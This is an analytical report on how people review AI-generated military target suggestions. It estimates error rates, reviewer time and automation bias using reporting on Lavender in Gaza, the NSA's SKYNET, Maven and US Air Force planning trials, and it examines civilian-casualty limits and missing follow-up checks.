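If 5 percent of the 1,000 suggestions are wrong, the list contains 50 errors. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of them leave 10, and reviewers who catch 30 percent leave 35. The 5 percent figure could be far too low. At the 60 percent accuracy Maven reached in tests, the list would contain 400 errors. But those tests, as Tech Brew describes them, measured whether the software mistook things like trucks for trees, not whether the targets were lawful.

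Naito points out that the staff see only the errors they catch. If 50 suggestions are wrong, reviewers who catch 80 percent of them reject 40, and reviewers who catch 30 percent reject 15. A commander who watched only the rejections would conclude that the software had become more accurate, when the number of wrong approvals had risen from 10 to 35. To tell whether the software has improved or the reviewers are missing more errors, somebody with plenty of time has to re-examine a sample of the approved targets.

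The share of errors missed depends partly on review time. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that a reviewer catches the easy errors in the first few minutes and fewer with each further minute. If a 30-minute check catches 80 percent of errors and their curve holds, a 14.4-minute check catches 54 percent and misses 23 of the 50 errors. A five-minute check misses 38, and a 20-second check misses 49.

The real curve for target review isn't public, and short checks may catch even fewer errors than this one suggests. If it takes ten minutes to open the folder and find the right pictures, a five-minute check can catch only what is obvious from the summary screen. But good software could bring the pictures up at once, and then 15 minutes might achieve what used to take 30. This is the best argument for expecting faster review to be just as thorough. A military could test it by planting known errors in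 a list and counting how many its reviewers found.

Patent offices provide some evidence that less time makes review more lenient. Naito cites research on examiners who receive fewer hours per application after a promotion. They search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less often valid. This happens even though promoted examiners have more experience, which should make them better. A patent is very different from a target, so the finding supports the direction of the effect but is weak evidence of its size in a headquarters.

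Checking a sample finds only the errors in that sample. According to Ynetnews, the Israeli army approved extensive use of Lavender because its intelligence unit had judged the sample 90 percent correct. If our headquarters checks 100 of its 1,000 suggestions perfectly, it will find about five errors and leave about 45 among the 900 unchecked suggestions. A sample also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Ten errors in a sample of 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent.

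### What a lower cutoff score adds

When the headquarters runs short of targets, it can lower the cutoff score. Suppose the first 1,000 suggestions have a precision of 95 percent, so 50 are wrong, and a lower cutoff adds another 1,000. The new suggestions all scored lower than the first 1,000, so if the score predicts accuracy, more of them will be wrong. If their precision is 80 percent, they add 200 errors. The longer list then contains 250 errors among 2,000 suggestions, an overall precision of 87.5 percent.

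Average precision has dropped by only 7.5 percentage points, but the number of errors is five times as high. Before lowering the cutoff, a commander should ask how precise the added suggestions would be, which economists would call the marginal precision. The second thousand also contains 800 correct targets, a gain to weigh against the errors.

A longer list also leaves less time for each check. If the headquarters still has 500 reviewer-hours for the doubled list, each suggestion gets 15 minutes instead of 30. On the same curve, reviewers catch 55 percent of errors instead of 80 percent, and wrong approvals rise from 10 to 112.

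The NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a leaked set of slides from 2012 covering 55 million phones, shows a similar decline further down the list. The agency was already monitoring six of the 100 phones that the best version of the software scored highest. It was also monitoring 15 of the next 400, so the share fell from 6 percent to just under 4 percent. This share is only a rough stand-in for precision, because being under surveillance doesn't prove that a phone's owner was a courier.

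The slides also show how software can test well and still produce a poor list. The agency had only seven known courier phones to test with. At a cutoff that missed half of the known couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of ordinary phones in one test. Extra training data brought this down to 0.008 percent. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) notes that 0.18 percent of 55 million is about 99,000 people. Even the lower rate gives 4,400. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, the better version would flag 500 of them along with 4,400 other people, so only about one flagged phone in ten would belong to a courier.

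Widening the definition of a target also lengthens the list, but it may not reduce measured precision. Sources told +972 Magazine in *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* that Israeli officials had lowered the criteria for killing people in their homes. Some names that would once have counted as mistakes may then have counted as correct. "Once you go automatic, target generation goes crazy," said one source quoted by Fortune (2024).

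### Errors that come in groups

So far we have assumed that the 50 errors are scattered at random through the list. If each suggestion had an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong, the daily number of errors would fall between about 36 and 64 on 19 days out of 20, and reviewers would get used to seeing a few every day.

However, many errors share a cause. Suppose 200 of the suggestions rely on the same old map, which has a one-in-four chance of being wrong about all of them. The average is again 50 errors, but the actual number is either zero or 200. When the map is right, a sample of these suggestions would contain no errors, and the system would look perfect. If the weather changes, as it did in an exercise that Probasco describes, the vision model may get worse at reading every picture taken that day.

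Models that score people have the same problem. One of SKYNET's highest-scoring phones probably belonged to Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas to report. The slides list him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied. If reporting trips can resemble a courier's travel, the model is likely to give high scores to other war correspondents too, and to drivers and aid workers who use the same roads.

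A second reviewer helps less when errors share a cause. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors independently, only 4 percent get past both, or two out of 50 wrong targets. But if both rely on the same wrong map, the second will probably miss the same ten targets as the first. An independent source of evidence, such as a recent photograph, would help more than another reviewer using the same file. A shared cause also makes some errors easier to remove, because a reviewer who recognises the fault in one suggestion can withdraw all the others that depend on the same source.

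Errors can also build up when one program works from another's output. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes targeting systems as several algorithms chained together, each with its own flaws. If a suggestion depends on three steps that are each right 95 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the suggestion will be right about 86 percent of the time. The list of 1,000 would then contain about 143 errors, even though each program scored 95 percent when tested.

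### Checks that go out of date

A reviewer can only confirm what was true when somebody collected the evidence. Afterward, people go home, launchers are moved, and barracks become schools. Suppose a mobile target has a 2 percent chance of moving each hour. After the nine-hour wait at the headquarters with 15 reviewers, about 17 percent of the locations would be out of date, and after a day about 38 percent would be.

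The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) quotes a +972 source who said the army had attacked houses many times when the person it was targeting wasn't there. In those cases, the name on the list and the address may both have been correct. Checking the house just before the attack might have helped, but a longer review of the person's file would not have.

Buildings change more slowly, but their entries can stay on a list for years. If 1% of sites change use each year and nobody updates the entries, about 96 of 1,000 ten-year-old entries will be wrong. The targets in Iran on the first day included a school in a building that had once been part of a military complex, according to media reports cited by Al-Monitor (2026).

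A second check just before the strike deals with much of this, but it also takes time. If each of the 1,000 targets gets another ten minutes, the total rises from 500 reviewer-hours to 667, and the minimum from 21 reviewers to 28. This also applies to lists that analysts compiled in peacetime, because the second check has to happen on the day of the strike even if they had months for the first.

If the 15 reviewers always take the oldest suggestion first, every check soon starts hours late. If they take the newest first, they work with fresh evidence, but the 280 suggestions a day that they don't reach keep getting older. The headquarters then needs a rule for deleting those, or somebody may treat them as approved just because they are still on the screen.

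### Several reviewers in turn, and other gaps in the model

A real target passes through several people with different jobs, but the model treats reviewers as interchangeable. Suppose the 30 minutes consist of 20 for an analyst, eight for a lawyer and two for a commander. The headquarters then needs at least 14 analysts, six lawyers and two commanders at work. If it has only three lawyers, it can complete 540 targets a day. Adding analysts, or giving them faster software, would only lengthen the queue for legal review. Bartolucci and Vivo likewise define a team's capacity by its scarcest reviewers instead of its headcount.

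Several stages of review can also catch more errors. If analysts catch 60 percent of errors and lawyers catch half of the rest, 80 percent are caught before the commander looks. This works only if the lawyers examine the evidence again. If they rely on the analyst's summary, they can judge whether the described target is lawful but not whether the description is true. When a lawyer sends a case back with a question, the analyst has to handle it twice, and the simple formula leaves out that extra work.

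The error count also gives every mistake the same weight. An empty warehouse and a full block of flats each count as one wrong target, and a strike on a correct target that kills 50 bystanders doesn't count as an error. The model also leaves out the opposite mistake, in which a hurried or cautious reviewer rejects a real rocket launcher that later fires. A headquarters could eliminate wrong approvals by rejecting everything, so the number of wrong approvals means little without the number of correct targets rejected.

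Reviewers could use their time better by dividing it according to risk, rather than evenly as in the example. They might spend two minutes on a tank in the desert and an hour on an occupied building, and an average of 14.4 minutes per suggestion could then be enough for some lists. But they would need a reliable way to tell which suggestions are risky. The system's own confidence score is a poor guide to errors caused by an old map, because it may be just as high for those suggestions.

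Finally, the curve for catching errors depends only on minutes. It does not account for how tired a reviewer is after ten hours, or how the last 200 correct suggestions affect how that person looks at the next one.

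## How the operator's decision changes

Reviewing a finished suggestion is a different job from developing a target, though a log might record half an hour of either in the same way. The analyst who developed the warehouse on the edge of town as a target started with a roof and some trucks and asked what the evidence showed. A reviewer who gets the warehouse from a decision support system starts with the conclusion that it is a rocket store and asks whether there is a reason to reject it.

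The difference matters most when evidence is missing. The warehouse does not become a target if the analyst never finds out what is in the crates, because the folder stays incomplete. But a reviewer who has no picture of the crates will probably approve the suggestion, since nothing on the screen contradicts it, unless reviewers are required to refuse whatever they can't confirm.

### What the reviewer no longer does

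Israel's older procedure for killing a named person shows how much human work AI suggestions can remove. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), before October 2023 an officer had to cross-check the evidence that a man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and phone details, and establish when he was at home. The army called this "incrimination". Staff could do it by hand because the target list held only a few dozen people.

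An analyst who has put together a target folder knows things that may never reach it, such as a lead that went nowhere or a second man with the same name. An operator reviewing an AI suggestion sees mainly the evidence behind it. Looking for the rest would mean repeating much of the analyst's job, which would use up the time the AI saved. Cross-checking also gets harder, because the operator needs a source that the model didn't use.

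Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, separates two questions that reviewers can easily confuse: whether a person belongs to the enemy force (classification) and whether the man at a given address is that person (identification). Under established procedures, soldiers usually face only one. A patrol that meets armed men has to classify them but doesn't need their names, while a team hunting a known commander only has to identify him. Software that picks a name out of phone data and then tracks the phone raises both questions, so an operator can classify the named person correctly and still misidentify whoever is carrying the phone. Identification can also fail without AI, as when NATO hit the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war because it mistook the embassy for another building.

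### What remains and what is new

The reviewer can still approve, refuse or defer a suggestion. Deferring suits doubtful cases because it sends the suggestion back for more evidence, but somebody must have time to gather that evidence. If the target is a missile launcher that will be gone in an hour, deferring has the same effect as refusing.

The order of the target list matters more than it used to, because reviewers may never reach the bottom. If software ranks the targets, as it reportedly did for targets in Iran, reviewers have accepted its assessment of each target's military importance before they open the first file.

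Reviewers also have to judge when to trust the system. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, advise commanders to ask whether a system has a well-defined scope, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how its operator understands the output. Operators cannot always tell when a system performs worse in a new setting.

A reviewer can't answer such questions from one file. To interpret a score of 80, the reviewer would have to know how often people with that score had recently turned out to be fighters in this war. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute sees little reason to think that people who double-check AI can catch every mistake. Few people claim they can, and it would be more useful to know what share of mistakes they catch.

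Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, argues in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) that analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation. They have traditionally learned this by developing targets themselves, so the skill may be harder to pass on in a force whose analysts only screen suggestions. Nadibaidze and colleagues are similarly wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role, when in many cases the software appears to weaken it.

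### Twenty seconds per name

The most detailed public account of such screening comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who told +972 Magazine about Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. For suspected junior fighters, they said, the only required check on the name was whether the person was male. The military wings had no women, so a woman's name meant the machine had probably made a mistake. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, got through dozens a day, and added nothing as a human except a stamp of approval.

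This check can find only one kind of error. The officers said Lavender sometimes flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with an operative, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned. The check would pass a son, older brother or other man to whom the target had given his phone, which B. said was how most mistakes arose.

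The army knew from its own sample that about 10 percent of the names were wrong. If that rate still held when the list reached its peak of 37,000, about 3,700 of the people on it were not members, and the check could not detect the men who were wrongly listed.

B. checked dozens of names a day, but at 20 seconds each, even ninety would take only half an hour. He presumably had other duties, but he could have spent ten times as long on each name and finished in five hours, so a shortage of review time doesn't fully explain the 20 seconds. On the account of another officer, who defended the practice, the short check was a policy for junior militants as a class. He thought it worth an intelligence officer's time to verify a senior commander but not a junior militant, and for juniors he accepted that the army would sometimes attack by mistake and kill civilians.

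B. also defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. This argument has some merit, since emotions don't affect a score, and many reviewers were grieving or angry in October 2023. But the score only determined who was suggested as a target. People still decided how many bystanders could be killed along with him, and B. called those early rules very lenient.

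### The army's account

The Israeli military denies most of this. The Guardian published its full statement in *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). The army described Lavender as a database, not a list of confirmed operatives whom it could attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and commanders to assess the expected military advantage and collateral damage for each one rather than "categorically". It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

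Much of the statement concerns what directives and procedures require, while the officers described what they did. Both could be accurate if practice departed from the rules, and later reporting suggests that it did in some units. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets. At least eight officers said that the amount of verification varied by unit. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his part in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The army replied that this was never policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

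Kingsley's evidence supports the claim that some reviewers barely checked names, but makes it unlikely that every unit worked this way. The +972 officers also disagree about dates. Some said the army gave blanket approval for Lavender's list about two weeks into the war, while another, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two. They may have served in different units or remembered the timing differently. Either way, multiplying 37,000 names by 20 seconds does not show how long the reviews took.

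RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* assesses that the army used these tools more for speed than for accuracy, though outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

### Decisions about thousands of people at once

A force that attacks a few dozen people can decide on each one individually, but with tens of thousands of candidates, most of the important decisions concern groups. Wolf calls such a group a class of target, for example all active members of a particular armed group. Once someone has declared the class lawful to attack, the only question left about each person is whether he belongs to it. US forces do something similar without AI. After they declare an enemy group hostile, soldiers may fire on any member they have positively identified.

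The table lists group-level decisions that officers described in Gaza.

| Decision | Who made it | Whom it affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which ranks to attack | Military leadership, by an order on 7 October 2023 | All fighters, including the lowest-ranking | Kingsley |
| Whom the model learns from | The military's data science team | Everyone with a score | +972 Magazine |
| Where to set the cutoff score | Unclear; officers said they attacked "at a lower threshold" on slow days | Up to 37,000 people | +972 Magazine |
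| How many civilians a strike may endanger | Military leadership | People near any target | Kingsley |
| Which checks to skip | The army, after the sample check | Suspected junior militants on Lavender's list | +972 Magazine |
| Whom to track to their homes | Sometimes relatively low-ranking officers | About 1,200 people in one case | +972 Magazine |

Rank is a poor guide to how many people these decisions affect. One officer added about 1,200 people to a home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He said this made sense to him at the time but seemed a serious decision in retrospect. Reviewing those names for 20 seconds each would take nearly seven hours.

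The choice of training data is even easier to overlook, because a reviewer months later would see only a high score. A source who worked with the data science team said the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If so, the model would have learned to treat communicating like a civil servant as a sign of being a fighter.

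Reviewers can refuse individual names, but not the cutoff that decides which names reach them. They may not even know when it has changed, since a name added under a stricter cutoff can look the same as one added under a looser one. Wolf notes that a higher standard of accuracy lets more real fighters slip through. Whoever sets the cutoff makes that trade-off for the whole list, and the choice probably affects more lives than any single approval. Yet the public knows little about who made it in Gaza. Officers revealed that the cutoff had moved, but no account gives its values, and the order of 7 October became public only in December 2024.

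### How many civilians a strike may endanger

Israeli protocols have four levels of permitted risk to civilians: none, up to five deaths, up to ten, and up to 20. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, Kingsley reports, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be hurt, and the limit rarely rose to ten or more. The order of 7 October made 20 the standard and let mid-ranking officers approve strikes at that level themselves. The +972 officers gave limits of 15 or 20 for a junior militant. B. said the limit fell to five after a week and then rose again. While it was five, he said, it was hard to attack anyone whose family was at home.

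The army acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after the attack of 7 October, but maintained that it had followed the law. Strictly speaking, this is compatible with its statement that it makes no categorical assessments, because an officer with a ceiling of 20 deaths could still refuse a strike that would kill three people for too little gain. But an officer whom +972 calls A. said that the principle of proportionality did not exist in practice, and other sources said that nobody weighed cases individually.

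The United States has also used numerical limits. Peter Gersten, a general who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, has said that the limit on expected civilian deaths was typically zero when the target was a low-level commander, and that he needed special permission from the head of Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. Difficult cases therefore went to a more senior person. According to the Gaza testimony, a higher limit left such cases with mid-ranking officers, who could then approve a strike simply because it fell within the limit.

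A limit on how many civilians each strike may endanger doesn't limit the total, which grows with the target list. On the evening of 8 October, the Israeli command set a daily cap as well, allowing strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day, enough for 25 strikes that each endangered the maximum of 20. Military officials described the cap as a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a law-of-war scholar at the US military academy at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota they had to reach. The command removed the cap two days later, and officers could then approve as many strikes as they believed were legal.

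### An estimate for the neighbourhood

When a fixed limit settles most cases, a great deal depends on the forecast that staff compare with it. In earlier wars, intelligence staff spent a lot of time establishing who was in a house. In 2023 they routinely used a formula instead, according to 17 soldiers and officials who spoke to the Times. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks in size, and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with pre-war levels. Then, for a given building:

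expected civilians = residents before the war × share of the sector's people still there

If half the neighbourhood had left, a house that normally held ten people counted as holding five. A source in the +972 investigation (reprinted by Green Social Thought) said the results were not always whole numbers. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the digital tools the army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

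Such an estimate can be right for a neighbourhood but badly wrong for a single house, because people crowd together in wartime. Suppose a sector has 100 houses with ten residents each, and 80 percent of the people leave. The formula gives two people per house, and the total of 200 is correct. But if those 200 people are sheltering in five houses, with 40 in each, the formula undercounts each of those houses by 38 people and overcounts each of the 95 empty ones by two.

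Something like this happened on the edge of Gaza City on 16 November 2023, when the army hit a three-storey house while attacking what it said was a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war, but two surviving brothers told the Times that 52 people were inside that day and at least 42 died. Most of the area's residents had left. If a fifth remained, which is only a guess, the formula would have given an estimate of about three people in the house. Even tracing the residents' phones might have failed, because the network had gone down across Gaza several hours earlier.

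Officers had better methods. They could try to trace the phones of a building's other known residents, which could take more than an hour, or hack the target's phone and listen to the people around him. Seven officials and soldiers said they often lacked the time or resources for this, especially with low-ranking militants. From November, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's assessments were badly inaccurate. Israeli Air Force analysts asked for more drone surveillance, but according to internal assessments, little or no action was taken for at least several weeks. The army did not address the model in its reply to the Times.

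A reviewer who sees a forecast of three deaths, when the limit is 20, has no obvious reason to hesitate. The forecast's weakness is in its method, which somebody chose for thousands of houses at once.

### Strikes without a follow-up

In earlier wars, after a strike on a named person, Israeli intelligence checked whether he was dead and how many civilians had died with him, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. The +972 sources said that, to save time, the army dropped this check for junior militants marked by AI. They got a report on whether the building had blown up and moved on. Eleven officers involved in target selection told the Times that even the army's reviews of strikes rarely tried to count the civilian dead, so the officers had almost no way of telling how accurate the model was.

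The missing follow-up check might have helped protect people in later strikes, though not those in the building already hit. Without it, reviewers could not find out whether the 90 percent figure still held, or whether a house they had approved on a forecast of three people had contained 50. Israel suspended some rules because its leaders feared an invasion from Lebanon as well and thought they had to act drastically. That might justify postponing the check for some days, but it is a weaker reason for abolishing it, because a force that plans to strike thousands more targets benefits most from knowing the results of the first strikes.

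### Whether refusing costs more than approving

The officers described steady pressure to produce targets. B. said that superiors shouted at his team to bring more. Five officers told the Times that many intelligence officers were encouraged to propose a certain number each day. In a unit that counts targets, only approvals add to the day's figure.

A reviewer also has more to fear from a wrong refusal than from a wrong approval. If a reviewer wrongly refuses a name, a fighter lives and may kill soldiers, and colleagues may remember who let him go, whereas probably nobody will discover a wrong approval without a follow-up check. By December 2024, only two officers were known to have lost their posts over the air campaign, for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers, and no one had been charged. A military panel was investigating hundreds of strikes. Refusing also takes more effort,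 since the reviewer has to find something wrong in a file that somebody else, or some software, put together.

Some testimony suggests the opposite. An officer called C. said that if an attack fell through, nobody cared, because there were "another 36,000 waiting". With a list that long, rejecting one doubtful name barely affects the campaign. A commander could use this advantage by telling reviewers to keep only the clearest cases.

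B., however, remembered days when the targets ran out and his team lowered the cutoff to get more. On any given day, many of the 36,000 presumably scored too low or were not at home. Refusing one target may therefore have had little consequence, but a reviewer who refused often would have left the unit short of its number. This interpretation rests on a few interviews, and nobody has published how often reviewers refused or what happened to those who did. Experiments on automation bias can test part of it, but few include a superior officer pressing for more targets.

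### The US position

American officials and officers stress that people make every final decision. Global Security Review cites the US Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, under which commanders remain the final authority for approving targeting activities and acceptable levels of risk. David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose the critical distinction is between AI supporting the process that leads to a strike and AI controlling it. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point recommends that AI augment, and not replace, the checks on rules of engagement, proportionality and military necessity.

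The head of an Israeli military data science centre made much the same point in a 2023 lecture, saying that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions" shortly after explaining that his team ranked the results and set the threshold. B. was a person and approved the names, so a rule that a person must decide is not enough. The Modern War Institute's version is more useful because it specifies the work that people should keep doing.

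The FM 3-60 wording also covers group-level decisions, since a commander sets acceptable risk for many strikes at a time. It makes a named commander responsible for those decisions. If US forces follow it, a junior officer shouldn't be able to add 1,200 people to the target list because there are few targets that day.

### Where the saved time goes

The best argument for these systems is that they free people to think. Drew Cukor estimated that staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If he was right, that was a terrible use of trained analysts. CSIS argues that the Maven Smart System lets analysts focus on what matters most.

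In a ten-hour day, Cukor's split comes to 582 minutes of gathering and 18 of analysis. Suppose that was the work for one target, and software cuts the gathering to an hour. The analyst could then spend nine hours thinking about that target, or still spend 18 minutes on each and get through seven or eight a day. The commander's demand for targets determines which happens.

Even if gathering took no time, analysis time could grow to only about 33 times what it was. Once each analyst handles more than 33 times as many targets, each target gets less analysis time than before. A US Army unit told the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, that it had used AI to identify 55 targets a day and could reach 5,000, or 91 times as many, with more advanced tools, according to Slashdot's *US Army Says It Could Acquire Targets Faster With 'Advanced AI'*. With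 the same staff and no gathering, each target would get just over a third of the analysis time in Cukor's original split. The unit was already using AI to reach 55, so it had probably saved some of the gathering time already, which would leave even less to gain. The 5,000 is a forecast, though, and the Army might add staff or approve only a small part of what it identified.

Cukor's figure is a recollection from an interview, not a measurement. Gathering data also has some value, since an analyst who pulls ten reports from ten systems has at least glanced at each one, and developers learn part of what they know about a case this way. But Maven's shared map makes it quick to look up a second source, and people probably check more when checking is easy.

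There is little evidence from practice, and it is mixed. Sign-offs reportedly rose from 30 to 80 an hour with Maven, which cut the time for each from two minutes to 45 seconds. At that pace, officers used the time saved to sign off more targets. But 80 was the most an officer could do in an hour, not the usual number, and the February 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria were few enough to leave time for checking.

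In Gaza, the pressure seems to have eased when bombs became scarce. Israel used nearly 15,000 munitions a month at the peak in October and November 2023, and under 2,500 a month between February and May 2024. E. said the army had stopped bombing junior militants mainly to avoid wasting bombs, and other sources mentioned American pressure. The command also tightened its limits. From 5 November, officers needed special permission to endanger more than ten civilians in a strike on a low-ranking militant who posed no imminent threat, and by late January they needed it for nearly all such strikes.

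Faster software therefore seems most likely to improve judgement when something else already limits the number of strikes. In Iran, the supply of aircraft and munitions probably limited strikes after the first days, so US reviewers may have had much more time per target than the headlines about speed suggest. The Pentagon has not published how long reviewers spent on each target.

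## What experiments show about people checking machine suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice even though it is better than one's own judgement. In target review, automation bias could lead an operator to approve a man wrongly listed as a target, while algorithm aversion could lead a commander to ignore a correct warning that a building is a school. Researchers have rarely tested either tendency on military tasks.

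### Cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the closest experiment to target review. The participants were 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. Each participant used the wings and tail to judge whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or the enemy. They did five practice rounds, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In most of the ten rounds, after answering, they received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

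To measure automation bias, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which the picture contained enough information to determine the answer. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These percentages understate the problem because they include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

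The adjustment matters because the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the adjustment, but five practice pictures are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues think military training probably helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

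Cadets also considered how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told testing was still going on. The public made almost no distinction. The cadets' approach is sensible as long as the description is true. The same habit may lead officers to rely more heavily on a system when their superiors tell them it is 90 percent accurate, as the Israeli army's sample check suggested for Lavender.

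The reported rate of algorithm aversion is far higher, at 44 percent of trials for cadets and 45 percent for the public. But the researchers counted every trial in which someone received correct advice and did not switch, which seems to include people who were right from the start. Each of the 236 cadets had five easy rounds, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so we would expect about 524 such trials. The researchers counted 516, so they almost certainly included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Many of the trials counted as aversion were probably correct answers that needed no change.

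The cadets' task of sorting friend from enemy in a few seconds is fairly similar to checking a box a vision model has drawn around a vehicle. But they saw only ten test pictures, in a survey that typically took 12 minutes, and nobody's life depended on their answers. They also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a reviewer of target suggestions usually sees the machine's conclusion first, which probably makes an independent judgement harder.

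The experiment also tested individuals acting alone. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standing procedures require staff to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the error comes from senior officers' decisions and not from the operator's bias. Some of the Gaza testimony fits this description, because officers said the short check was army policy for junior militants. Even an operator with no automation bias would have approved wrong names under such a policy.

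### Reversing a threat judgement

People change their minds much more readily when they can't go back to the evidence. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone war with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey pictures for 0.65 seconds each, with a symbol marking each place as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory whether it was enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, after which participants gave a final answer and chose whether to fire a missile.

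When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their judgement 58 percent of the time in the laboratory and 67 percent online. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the laboratory and from 65 to 41 percent online. Participants changed their answers only slightly more often with a talking, gesturing humanoid than with a machine that displayed its answer in a text box, so an ordinary computer screen might have much the same effect.

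The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. On average they were only about 55 percent confident in their first answer, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was guessing. Reviewers in Gaza lacked similar feedback when the army stopped checking whom its strikes had killed.

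When the robot agreed with participants, they kept their answer almost every time and their confidence rose by about 16 points out of 100, although the agreement was random. If a headquarters uses one program to check another, a match between them could reassure reviewers in the same way, even when both rely on the same faulty data.

Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble military threat detection, and their participants were not soldiers. Participants also showed some caution about killing, since they were less likely to reverse a judgement that a place was civilian than one that it was hostile. The 58 and 67 percent figures are therefore not estimates of how often an analyst would defer to the machine.

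In the aircraft study, where people could check the wings and tail against a guide, even the public followed wrong advice in fewer than one in five cases. The two studies used different samples, and the aircraft figure includes cases in which the wrong advice matched a wrong first answer, so part of the gap between their results comes from how the researchers counted. But people probably resist bad advice better when they can see the evidence for themselves. If so, a reviewer who checks a box around a truck is better able to reject a wrong suggestion than one who checks a score software calculated from phone data.

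### Air Force planning trials

The US Air Force has run a more realistic series of trials, called DASH, with serving officers and software that companies built for the purpose. The software mostly works after somebody has identified the target, proposing how to attack it, including which aircraft and weapons to use.

In the second trial, in summer 2025, human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Major General Robert Claude said the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. A reviewer needs more expertise to notice such an error than to notice an obvious one, such as a tank assigned to an air mission. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments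 With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people and that, in one case, a single adjustment would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, that in the third trial the best AI system took less than a minute and 97 percent of its plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans were viable. This compares the best of several machines with typical human performance, and Henley doesn't say how many plans either percentage is based on. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that "at least one" of the algorithms was both faster and less error-prone than the humans, which leaves open how the others did. The simulation also didn't fully include weather, and people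 added its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. So the trial was a weak test of the kind of mistake Claude had described.

Even so, the human result is a reason not to assume that the older method is safe. If fewer than half of the plans that trained crews made by hand were viable, a force that rejects AI planning because of its errors might make more errors. The human result also affects how to interpret the second trial, because software can be as accurate as people and still be wrong much of the time.

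The large numbers of plans in these trials matter less for reviewers than large numbers of target suggestions would. In the second trial, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. A commander needs only one of those 300 and can ignore the rest, whereas each target suggestion that a reviewer approves may lead to a separate strike.

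A larger trial in May 2026 came closer to target suggestion because its software also identified and categorised objects of interest before matching weapons to them. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) quotes a captain who said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time (about ten minutes each). The Air Force was still analysing the data. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the Air Force's account of a trial reported in July 2026, quotes a scientist who said that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's cognitive resources, but it gives no figures for speed or validity.

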